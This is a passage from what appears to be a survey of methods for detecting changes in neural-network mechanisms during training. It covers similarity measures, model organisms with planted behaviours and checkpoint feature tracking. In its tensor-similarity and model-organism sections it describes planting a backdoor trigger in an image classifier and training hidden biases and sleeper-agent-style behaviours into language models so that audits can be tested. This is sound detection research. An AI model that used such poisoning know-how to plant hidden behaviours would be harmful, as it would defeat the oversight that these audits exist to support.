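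They also compared networks that had learned the same task from different random weights. Pairs that classified images by texture had an average similarity of 0.41, while pairs that classified them by shape averaged 0.62, about the same as pairs of untrained networks. A single cutoff for "same mechanism" would not suit both tasks.

Other measures make a different trade. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) pairs up directions from the two networks so that their activations correlate as strongly as possible, and then averages the correlations. Orthogonal Procrustes distance scales both sets of activations to the same overall size, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the squared distance that remains, from 0 to 2. In the two-direction examples, the measures give these values:

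| Change | Has the mechanism changed? | CKA | Average CCA correlation | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One direction stretched tenfold | No | 0.71 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Weak direction carries a new quantity | Yes | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

CCA weights weak and strong directions equally. It seems ideal in this example, but it would also have fallen to 0.5 if the weak direction had carried only noise and that noise had changed.

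### Benchmarks of similarity measures

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether similarity measures are sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning that they ignore changes that do not. Their language experiments used versions of BERT, an early language model. All the comparisons were between separately trained models, or between a model and an edited copy of itself, so none followed a network through training.

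The specificity test compared two BERT models that differed only in random seed. PWCCA, a weighted version of CCA, scored the two models' seventh layers as less similar to each other than one model's seventh layer was to any other layer in the same model, apparently because it gave too much weight to noise. CKA did better, and Procrustes distance fell between the two.

The sensitivity test deleted directions from the activations of BERT's last layer, weakest first, until each measure showed a larger difference than a change of random seed would cause. CKA reached this threshold only with 97% of the directions deleted, when the accuracy of a probe for whether a film review was positive had dropped from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance reached it with about 85% deleted, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted, when accuracy was 75%.

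They also computed the rank correlation between each similarity measure and differences in performance. A correlation of 1 would mean the measure ordered the models perfectly.

| What varied between models | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random seed and deleted directions | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
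| Seed of fine-tuning | Accuracy on trick sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The test with trick sentences comes closest to a change of mechanism with unchanged behaviour. Its 100 models performed about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on the trick pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The similarity measures partly reflected this difference, even though they used activations from ordinary pairs only. The results in the last two rows are much less encouraging, and Ding and colleagues present them as a challenge for future measures.

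*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of testing to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests check whether a measure reflects differences in the networks' predictions. In the other four, the correct answer is known from the test's design. For example, one trains some groups of networks on correct labels and others on partly or fully random ones. Another adds a shortcut to the inputs that reveals the label more reliably for some groups than for others. In both tests, networks from the same group should score as more alike than networks from different groups.

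The table gives results for one dataset and one architecture per domain. A score of 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly. Jaccard similarity compares which inputs are nearest neighbours in each network. The last measure is the size of the difference between the two tables of input similarities.

| Measure | Random labels: graphs / text / images | Shortcuts: graphs / text / images |
|---|---|---|
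| CKA | 0.66 / 0.59 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.38 / 1.00 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.43 / 0.49 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 0.43 / 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.43 / 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Difference of tables | 0.92 / 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.37 / 0.57 |

No measure was consistently best. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. In the shortcut test on text, no measure scored above 0.64. These low scores may not be entirely due to the measures, because Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully control what the networks learned, so two networks from the same group could behave alike but work differently inside. The benchmark also contains only fully trained networks and compares only their last hidden layers, so it provides little evidence about when a measure's value would change during training.

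### Tensor similarity

All the measures so far depend on which inputs the researcher chooses. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* proposes tensor similarity, which needs no inputs because it compares the functions two networks compute directly from their weights. It applies only to networks built entirely from additions and multiplications. Their basic component is the bilinear layer, in which each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them together.

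Suppose one such network has a single hidden unit that computes (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*x*₁ − *x*₂). Another has two hidden units that compute *x*₁ · *x*₁ and *x*₂ · *x*₂, and its output is their difference. The weights look quite different, but multiplying out the first expression gives

*x*₁² − *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂*x*₁ − *x*₂² = *x*₁² − *x*₂²

Tensor similarity merges terms that differ only in order, such as *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₂*x*₁, and then compares the remaining coefficients with a form of cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 for these two networks. In general, it is 1 exactly when one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's for every possible input. For deeper networks, the calculation goes layer by layer, without listing every coefficient.

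This guarantee applies only to the function a network computes. If training replaced one procedure with another that computes the same function, such as multiplying a sum by a difference instead of subtracting two squares, tensor similarity would stay at 1. It could detect a switch from sorting to counting only through inputs on which the two disagree, such as the invalid list [1,2,7]. Any other change in how the network handled invalid lists would also lower the score.

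The study's first test used photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and a network with one bilinear layer. The experimenters trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, then added one digit per stage until the training data included all ten. A control stage followed, which only restarted the learning rate. They then removed the 9s and, in the last stage, put them back. Each stage lasted 20 epochs. The test provides a full series of checkpoints with planted changes at known times.

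Tensor similarity between checkpoints formed clear blocks that separated the stages with 9s from those without. The researchers could also restrict the measure to the part of the network's function that scores one digit. For the digit 9, the stages before 9s were introduced resembled the stage after they were removed, and all of these stages had almost nothing in common with those that included 9s. The control stage fell into the same block as the other stages with 9s, so the restart alone did not produce a boundary.

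As with other changes planted through the data, comparing outputs would also have revealed this one, because the network forgot how to recognise 9s. A more useful result for tracking is that a change recorded in one network can serve as a template for finding the same change in another. The experimenters took a second network, trained from a different random seed, and subtracted its function before it learned the digit 9 from its function afterwards. When they compared the first network's checkpoints with this difference, the similarity again dropped when the 9s disappeared and recovered when they returned.

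CKA and the cosine similarity of the weights gave much weaker patterns in this test. But the study computed CKA on the logits, the ten scores from which the network picks its answer, whereas researchers usually apply it to hidden activations. CKA is a poor choice for logits because it ignores rotations, so it would still be 1 if a network swapped its scores for 3 and 8 on every image. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well CKA would work on hidden activations.

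On addition modulo 113, tensor similarity divided training into three blocks: the initial network, memorisation and the final solution. The network kept reorganising after its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, and the frequencies of the Fourier algorithm settled only near the end of training. This fits the earlier evidence that the Fourier algorithm replaces memorisation gradually. A measure of function can distinguish a memorised table from the Fourier algorithm because they give different answers on unseen pairs.

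The backdoor test comes closer to a change that ordinary data does not reveal. Late in training, a tenth of the house-number images had a small black diamond in one corner and the label 9. The network learned to answer "9" for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images remained at 81%. For each measure, the study reports the contrast, which is the similarity within the blocks before and after the change minus the similarity between those blocks.

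| Measure | Contrast |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond works best, but it requires already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity singles out the affected digit without that knowledge. It is harder to say how reliable an alarm based on it would be. The study gives no contrasts for a run that continued on clean images, so readers cannot subtract the effect of ordinary drift. The measures also vary by different amounts in ordinary training, so comparing 0.24 for one with 0.15 for another is not enough to tell which would raise fewer false alarms.

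In its largest experiment, the study compared 101 checkpoints of a small two-layer bilinear language model. Tensor similarity showed several blocks with sharp boundaries, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. No one knows which mechanisms changed in this model, so the study could not score the boundaries.

A measure that covers all possible inputs also responds to weights that never matter in practice. The study tested this by training small networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, with inputs from nine distributions. For eight distributions, the correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of actual outputs was above 0.9. It was 0.61 for the ninth, where the last number was always −10 and so practically never the answer. Many of the weights in those networks did not affect outputs on realistic inputs but still counted towards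 the score.

The restriction to bilinear networks excludes nearly all current language models. Bilinear networks could still be good testbeds, because an experimenter could use tensor similarity to confirm that a network's function stayed the same while its mechanism changed.

### Congruity

The congruity test by Sun and Toneva compares two networks without naming their mechanisms. Variants of each network, made by altering components that do not affect the behaviour, show how much activations can differ when the mechanism does not. The calculation goes as follows:

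1. Draw two variants of the first network, *a* and *a*′, and two of the second, *b* and *b*′.
2. Run the same inputs through all of them and record the activations.
3. Score one point if *a* is at least as close to *a*′ as it is to *b*.
4. Score another point if *b* is at least as close to *b*′ as it is to *a*.
5. Repeat this *n* times, add up the points to get *s*, and compute 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

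Over ten rounds, the maximum score *s* is 20. If variants of the same network are always closer to each other than to variants of the other network, *s* is 20 and congruity is 0. If they are closer only half the time, as they should be when both networks share a mechanism, *s* is 10 and congruity is 1. An *s* of 14 gives a congruity of 0.6.

The distance in steps 3 and 4 is the error in predicting each network's activations as a linear function of the other's. Some harmless differences between networks, such as the order of neurons or a rotation of the activations, therefore don't affect it.

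Sun and Toneva's six programs for permutation detection work as follows:

| Program | What it does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorts the list and checks whether the gaps between neighbours are all equal | Sorting |
| 2 | Sorts in descending order, adds each entry's position and checks whether the results are all equal | Sorting |
| 3 | Sorts, interleaves the list with its reverse and compares the sums of neighbours | Sorting |
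| 4 | Sorts and checks whether odd and even numbers alternate | Sorting |
| 5 | Looks for two equal entries | Counting |
| 6 | Replaces each entry with the number of smaller entries and looks for repeats | Counting |

The 100 networks for each program had two to six layers and activation vectors of 32 to 2,048 dimensions. Congruity was high between networks that followed the same program, 0.43 between networks that followed different sorting programs, and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

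In the last result, congruity was close to zero even though program 6 and a transformer's sort both start by counting, for each entry, how many others are smaller. This makes the result more impressive than it would seem from the group names.

Sun and Toneva tested congruity on pretrained language models, using the task of identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. Earlier circuit studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 share one mechanism for this task and that Pythia models of several sizes share another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with the outputs those heads produce when the names in the sentence are swapped. On 200 sentences, average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

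This agrees with the circuit studies, but those studies relied on reverse engineering. The families also differ in more than their circuits. For example, all *Pythia* models saw the same text in the same order, which could also make their activations similar. Two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva could not explain.

Even the smallest of these models has 768 activations at each position, so an unrestricted regression could fit 200 sentences perfectly for any pair of models. The large gap between the families suggests this did not happen, but anyone applying the method to checkpoints should check the fit on new sentences.

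The absolute value of congruity is also hard to interpret. In another experiment, Sun and Toneva measured a congruity of 0.48 between how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech and how it predicts the next token in general. That is higher than the average for two different sorting programs. Under a fixed threshold, the GPT-2 pair would count as more alike than the sorting pair.

All of these experiments compare separate models. To use congruity on successive checkpoints, a researcher would have to find the irrelevant components again at each one, because they can change when a mechanism moves. The researcher would only need to identify components that can be altered without affecting the behaviour, not a complete circuit. But if a mechanism has backup copies, each copy can seem irrelevant when disabled alone because another takes over, and altering several at once could then break the behaviour.

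Congruity also depends on how much the variants differ. If a checkpoint has few irrelevant components, its variants will be almost identical, and ordinary drift between checkpoints will be larger than the differences among the variants. Congruity would then be near 0 even though the mechanism had stayed the same. The sorting networks avoided this problem because they came in many sizes, but a training run provides only one network to vary. Continued training on an unchanged program, as in the sorting testbed, would show how often drift alone lowers congruity when the mechanism has not changed.

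## Whether planted changes are easier to find than ordinary ones

Researchers test methods on planted changes in the hope that the results carry over to changes that nobody planted. The argument for carry-over has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The method found the planted change.
2. Planted and ordinary changes resemble each other in the respects the method relies on.
3. So the method will find ordinary changes.

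A known-answer test can establish that a method finds planted changes. We can only assume that the method also works on networks in which nobody knows the answer, and this assumption can hold for one method and fail for another. A method that looks for nonzero weights relies on a property of compiled transformers that trained networks lack. The difference SAEs that found Kumar's backdoor relied on fine-tuning having changed little else, whereas ordinary training changes many things at once.

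Language models provide the best evidence on the second premise, because researchers have planted behaviours in them in many ways. Model organisms, such as the sleeper agents, are language models that researchers train to have a specified behaviour so they can use them as test subjects.

### Traces on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned from harmful advice. Another six played a guessing game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on only sequences of numbers.

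They ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 unrelated web texts. For each of the first five token positions, they computed

*d* = average over all texts of (*h*(after) − *h*(before))

where *h* is the vector of activations in the middle layer. Averaging brings out whatever is constant. A part of the difference that varies randomly between texts shrinks about a hundredfold over 10,000 texts, because √10,000 = 100, while a shift common to all texts keeps its full size.

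They then interpreted *d* in two ways. First, they inserted it into the model's activations on a neutral prompt and recorded which words the model predicted next. For the cat-loving model, these included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". Second, they added a multiple of *d* to the activations while the model wrote. With this addition, a model with false beliefs about baking was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and wrote about a cake-baking method instead.

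At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were related to the fine-tuning topic. An agent based on GPT-5 identified at least the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of organisms when it had these results and could query the models five times. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 queries.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they restored the original model's activations along the direction of *d*. The organisms got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text, and the third gave no clear result.

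Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. The agent did about as well when organisms were compared with the base models from before chat training, so the narrow training had outweighed all of the chat training even though *d* included the effects of both. The second premise therefore looks false for this method, which relies on a constant shift that narrow fine-tuning produces and broad training mostly doesn't. A switch from sorting to counting might not produce such a shift either, since ordinary web text rarely contains a list for either mechanism to work on.

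Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents made a substantial difference. With 40,000 ordinary texts, the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the core topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, one of them much less, so the traces may have faded partly because the planted behaviour was weaker.

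### The same behaviour, trained seven ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for the strength of the behaviour. They built 61 model organisms from two base models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They planted harmless behaviours: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military.

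Six of the seven training techniques add the behaviour to a finished model. These six are three methods, each used with only the relevant data and again with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. Two of the methods use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example texts. One uses transcripts that show the behaviour, and the other uses documents that describe it. The third method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

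The seventh technique mixes the behaviour into normal post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. OLMo 2's developers published their data, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat its original DPO stage, which has 378,301 pairs of answers. They altered or added less than 2.5% of the data. The Gemma version is less natural because they applied the OLMo stage to a model that had already finished its own post-training.

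They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all models trained for a given behaviour showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. The typical rates were roughly 30% for the baking facts, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. They also checked that the behaviour rarely appeared elsewhere and that a language model could not guess it from ordinary outputs. The submarine models trained on documents failed the last check, so the main results exclude them.

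Four methods then measured how readable each behaviour was:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A second language model, which did not know the behaviour, read the oracle's answers and guessed what it was. The score is the share of correct guesses.
- For steering, a language model compared normal outputs with outputs produced while adding an average activation difference, as in the earlier study, and guessed the behaviour. A judge rated the guess from 1 to 5.
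- The logit lens converts activations from any layer into word probabilities as if they came from the last layer. The score is the total probability of relevant words among the top 100.
- The Jacobian lens does the same, with a correction for how representations change between layers.

Applying the judge for one behaviour to organisms with another gave an estimate of the noise in the oracle and lens scores. For the OLMo submarine organisms, the table shows the best logit-lens results across three layers, with the lens applied to the difference between each organism's activations and the original model's.

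| Training | Answers to military prompts that mention submarines | Probability of relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, blended into normal post-training | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| DPO afterwards, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| DPO afterwards, relevant data only | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, relevant data only | 75.2% | 0.687 |

Readability varies twentyfold, and the model that mentions submarines most often is the hardest to read. The strength of the behaviour can't explain that.

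Blending also made the other behaviours harder to find in most comparisons. The oracle method identified the behaviour in 10.8% of attempts on blended organisms, compared with 41.1% on average across all the trained organisms. Blended organisms had the lowest or second-lowest oracle and steering scores for essentially every behaviour and both base models, although the logit lens gave an exception for Italian food. Few other patterns were stable. The ranking of techniques changed with the behaviour and sometimes with the base model, and submarine organisms trained on newly generated data were harder to read than the originals. Repeating the baking experiments with the training data in a different order changed little, so the large differences are probably not due to chance. However, the baking facts were hard to read in most versions anyway.

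Unrelated data no longer had a consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo organisms, it substantially lowered the oracle score twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, but much of the disagreement may be because they kept the number of fine-tuning documents fixed and let the behaviour weaken, whereas Szablewski and colleagues trained every version to about the same strength. Their unrelated data may also have diluted the training less than intended, since about 36% of the main source was duplicates.

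A planted change can also be hard to find without being realistic. Szablewski and colleagues had each organism answer prompts, then trained a fresh copy of the other base model on those answers, a procedure called distillation. The oracle method succeeded in 16.3% of attempts on these student models, and in only 5.6% of attempts on students whose teacher was trained with DPO. This may be because the original training data had an unnatural style, while a student learns the behaviour from its teacher's ordinary way of writing.

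They set their SAE results aside because the results were too noisy. They used an existing SAE for Gemma 3 and counted how many of the features that became more active in an organism had descriptions related to its behaviour. On unrelated prompts, only one of twelve organisms exceeded the estimated noise level, at 6.2% of features against 5.7%. On prompts about military topics, all five submarine organisms exceeded it, but choosing those prompts requires already knowing roughly what the behaviour is. This is weak evidence against SAEs in general, because the test used a single dictionary from one layer of a small model, and each noise estimate used only seven control scores.

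### Organisms that training has damaged

In an October 2026 study, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, considered a further way in which model organisms can be unrealistic, which is that the training may damage them. They propose checking an organism against its base model in several respects:

- Behaviour: how often the organism shows the behaviour when the trigger is present, and how rarely it does otherwise.
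- Capability: its score on a broad knowledge test and the quality of its chat answers, each as a share of the base model's.
- Natural reasoning: whether a language model can tell the organism's written solutions to maths problems from the base model's. The score is 2 · (1 − accuracy), so 50% accuracy, which is guessing, gives 1 and 75% gives 0.5.
- Natural activations: one minus the share of words related to the behaviour that the method of Minder and colleagues reads from the activation difference.

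They first applied these checks to Pando, an existing set of models that follow a hidden rule when recommending cars. They chose 80 models trained with supervised fine-tuning, which had kept 85.7% of the base model's chat quality on average but scored only 0.467 for natural reasoning. Retraining them with DPO improved both. The logit lens became more useful for recovering the rule mainly in the models whose knowledge and chat quality had improved most. Changes in the four scores for capability and naturalness explained 25% of the variance in the lens's improvement beyond what the depth of the rule explained. For the other tools, the scores were not reliably related to recovery.

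Among the original organisms, the more capable ones had rules that were easier to recover. The organisms' general abilities could not have caused this correlation, because it also appeared for an agent whose only access to an organism was ten of its decisions. Simple rules were both easier to guess and less damaging to train into a model. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for this, none of the correlations between capability and recovery remained significant.

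They also re-examined 19 OLMo organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. When they applied the logit lens to an organism's own activations, it surfaced more relevant words in organisms that scored better on the knowledge test (rank correlation 0.76). The correlation is large, but the signal is very small, since the relevant words never reached a total probability of 0.1% in this setting in the original study. The correlation was only 0.16 when they applied the lens to the difference from an earlier model, as a comparison of checkpoints would.

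Finally, they trained organisms of their own by giving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one of three biases in answering medical questions. Each organism chose either aggressive treatment for young patients, low doses for Asian patients, or a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. The table averages all the capability and naturalness scores, including one for medical accuracy, over the organisms that had learned the bias well enough. A score of 1 means that an organism is indistinguishable from the base model.

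| Training | Age bias | Race bias | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.921 | 0.952 | 0.937 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with chat data | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.940 |
| DPO | 0.958 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| DPO with chat data | 0.956 | 0.973 | 0.979 |
| DPO, then merging | 0.970 | 0.987 | 0.983 |

DPO did less damage than supervised fine-tuning, mostly because it preserved medical accuracy. Adding chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The organisms' reasoning took on the formatting of the chat data, and with one dataset the share containing bullet points rose from 1.5% to 11.1%. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding chat data by default, while Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. The two groups were trying to remove different artefacts, and the medical organisms had almost no readable activation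 traces to begin with.

Merging moves an organism's weights part of the way back to the base model:

merged weights = (1 − *q*) · base weights + *q* · organism weights

If a weight is 2 in the base model and 3 in the organism, *q* = 0.8 gives 2.8. In one organism, the age bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as before merging, but at *q* = 0.6 and below it was too weak to count as installed. Merging gave the best average for every bias, although its advantage over plain DPO was small for race and gender.

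Wang and colleagues then had a language-model agent look for the bias in 163 organisms and report that their scores predict how much an audit reveals. But the direction of the relationship varies. Organisms with the race bias yielded more relevant words under the Jacobian lens if they had kept more medical accuracy (correlation 0.49), while those with the gender or age bias yielded fewer if they had kept more chat quality (−0.40 and −0.49). Only one of 60 correlations with the agent's own success survived correction for multiple testing. The scores are useful for rejecting damaged organisms, but they don't show whether an organism is an easy or a hard test.

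### Why failure is more informative than success

These results make a method's success on planted changes weaker evidence that it will find ordinary ones. Planted tests are still worth using, because a method that misses a strong change affecting every input will probably miss a weak change affecting few inputs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all candidate methods would find ordinary changes. On an easy test, 95% of these good methods pass, and so do 60% of the bad ones. Of the methods that pass, 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%, are good, which is not much more than the original 50%. Of those that fail, only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%, are good. On a harder test that 60% of good methods and 10% of bad ones pass, 86% of the methods that pass are good, but so are 31% of those that fail. A researcher therefore needs easy tests to eliminate bad methods with little effort, and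 hard tests to provide better evidence for the methods that remain.

The argument from failure holds only if the method ran properly and the test was easy for that method. It is doubtful that the crosscoders in Kumar's experiment ran properly. Researchers also cannot assume a test is easy just because someone planted the change. The distilled organisms were artificial and still hard to read, and the logit lens became more useful on the Pando organisms whose abilities retraining had restored.

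Experimenters can also vary how hard a planted change is to find and report that difficulty, which they can't do with an ordinary change. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on many versions of a behaviour, matching its strength across versions, and including distilled organisms as hard cases that take little effort to make. Minder and colleagues also remain optimistic about model organisms, provided the tests become harder and more realistic. An experimenter could, for example, vary the share of altered training data or the value of *q* and report the weakest change that a method still finds. The results would then carry over to ordinary changes if those were at least that easy to find. None of the three studies offers a way to measure how easy an ordinary change is to find, so researchers still have to discount success on planted changes by an unknown amount.

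### Finding a behaviour and dating a replacement

All three studies test whether a method can find an installed behaviour. They examine finished models, alone or in comparison with an earlier version, and none tests when during training the behaviour appeared. The behaviours are also additions rather than replacements of one way of solving a task with another. When a model starts to mention submarines, for example, the right prompt reveals the change without access to the model's internals.

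Tracking is easier in one respect, because an earlier checkpoint is always available for comparison. Szablewski and colleagues found that the oracle and the logit lens generally worked better with such a reference model. But successive checkpoints differ much less than a model does before and after fine-tuning. The blended OLMo runs processed 128 pairs of answers per step, so a pass through the 378,301 pairs takes about 2,960 steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, each interval would contain on average about a thirtieth of the full change, and even the full change was hard to read.

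Blended runs would still be a good starting point for testing how well methods date a change. An experimenter could repeat one, save the checkpoints, and measure how often the model mentions submarines and how readable the behaviour is at each checkpoint. An otherwise identical run on the unaltered data would give the false-alarm rate.

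## What can be checked in the checkpoints of pretrained language models

Researchers who track features or circuits through ordinary pretraining have no known answer to compare their results with, because nobody deliberately introduces a known change. Several studies that followed *Pythia* and similar models through training find that much still changes inside a model after its behaviour has settled. It is harder to tell whether one algorithm replaced another or the same one moved elsewhere in the model, and how much of the reported change is measurement error.

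### Following features through pretraining

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layer of each of three language models with about a billion parameters. One crosscoder covered Pythia's checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. Pythia's accuracy at subject–verb agreement ("the cats are", not "the cats is") rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed level.

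For each feature and checkpoint, they estimated how much setting the feature to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its sizes at all three. For example, if the effects are 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the feature's shares are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

By this measure, features for specific word pieces, such as "-ans" in "vans", became less important, while features for grammatical categories, such as prepositions, became more important. Many features mattered almost exclusively at one of the two checkpoints, 4 billion or 286 billion tokens, although accuracy hardly differed between them.

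Crosscoders trained from three random seeds reconstructed the activations well, but good reconstruction does not show that any particular feature is real. The training objective also contains the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues blamed for false new features. This problem affects the shares too, because if the penalty shrinks a feature's direction to zero at one checkpoint, the feature has no effect there. The shares also ignore the sign of an effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another counts as shared.

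*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents SAE-Track, a method that trains a separate SAE for each checkpoint. Each SAE starts from the weights of the previous one, so a latent keeps the same index across checkpoints, and every SAE after the first needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. In a *Pythia* model with 410 million parameters, features for single tokens existed before training began, while features for broader concepts formed gradually. Feature directions kept changing after the features' meanings had settled, and stabilised only late in training.

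To measure how a feature forms, SAE-Track takes the 25 inputs that activate it most at the final checkpoint. It checks how similar the model's activations on these inputs were to one another at earlier checkpoints, compared with activations on random inputs. This misses features that formed and later vanished, just as restricted loss can miss temporary frequencies in grokking. The single-token features at the start of training resemble those that Heap and colleagues found in random networks.

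Xu and colleagues checked that their SAEs behave like conventionally trained ones, and that features do not converge merely because each SAE starts from the previous one's weights. These checks are useful controls for the overall trend, but they do not give an error rate for following a single feature.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained SAEs independently at seven checkpoints of two *Pythia* models, in four layers of each. They matched latents from successive checkpoints if the latents' activity on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5, so a feature can still count as the same feature when its direction changes. New features appeared and old ones vanished about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards.

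They called a chain of matches persistent if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. The smaller model had 51 such chains and the larger one 49, and 73% and 59% of them existed by step 1,000 of 143,000. To test whether these features matter, they removed whole groups of them at the final checkpoint and measured how much the loss rose, in nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms):

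| Features removed together | 160 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | +0.90 | +0.52 |
| Features with a similar place in the hierarchy, not persistent | +0.57 | +0.14 |
| Features active about equally often, with no narrower features below them | −0.01 | +0.24 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first two rows overlap in the smaller model but not in the larger one. In the larger model, however, the third group mattered more than the second, so position in the hierarchy does not consistently predict importance. Most of the effect in the smaller model came from features that are hard to interpret, many of which respond to broken or unusual characters. Removing 19 of these raised the loss by 0.91, while removing the other 32 persistent features raised it by 0.001.

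Features may appear to persist partly because SAEs can find them reliably. SAEs recover frequent features more reliably than rare ones, so broadly active features would form longer chains even in a network that did not change. This fits Stecher and colleagues' finding that 43% of the broadest features at step 1,000 in the smaller model survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. When they repeated the analysis from other random initialisations, the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, but this does not show that each analysis found the same features.

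A count of vanished features can mislead, as one event in their data shows. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of the smaller model fell from 612 to 39. By the end of training, using the SAE's reconstructions of this layer harmed the model more than replacing every activation with its average. Ten times as much SAE training didn't bring the features back. The layer itself had changed, and its activations now varied along far fewer directions. An alarm would have been justified, but the drop doesn't show that the model lost nearly 600 pieces of information.

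All three studies validated their methods on pretrained models in which nobody knows which features should appear or vanish. Their controls therefore cannot measure how many real changes the methods missed or how many reported changes were false.

### Induction heads that come and go

Attention heads are easier to follow than features because their positions in the network are fixed and researchers don't have to learn a dictionary to find them. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads through up to ten checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

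Each test sequence consisted of random tokens in which a pair AB appeared once and A appeared again at the end. An induction head should attend from the second A to the B. Xu counted heads whose attention to the B was at least 50 times the baseline. Xu then compared the heads that met this threshold at the end of training with those that met it at the first checkpoint where any head did. The overlap (heads in both sets divided by heads in either) was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

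The models have similar numbers for different reasons. In OLMo, the one head that passed early still passed later and two more joined it, which gives one out of three, or 0.33. In the other two models, strong early heads lost the pattern. The two most selective early heads in OLMoE fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times.

Xu then disabled the heads that had lost the pattern. In Pythia, disabling three of them cut accuracy on the test sequences by 10.2 percentage points at the early checkpoint but did not reduce it at the final one. By then, the three heads had become attention sinks, which attend to the first token whatever the input is. Other heads had taken over their earlier function, as happens when a mechanism relocates.

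In OLMoE, by contrast, disabling the head that had fallen from 156 to 1 still lowered performance by 3.1 points at the end of training. The head now attended from a token to that token's previous occurrence, which Xu regards as another step of the same induction mechanism. The head had changed roles but was still part of the mechanism. A method that only tracks which heads pass the test would report that a head had left the mechanism in both models.

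These effects are small in absolute terms, because accuracy on the random sequences was only about 4–5% at the final checkpoint. Xu compared them with several random sets of heads from the same layers, which makes them more credible. However, each model comes from a single training run. The test also detects only one attention pattern, so it can show induction moving between heads but not a different algorithm replacing it.

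### Neurons that change while behaviour stays the same

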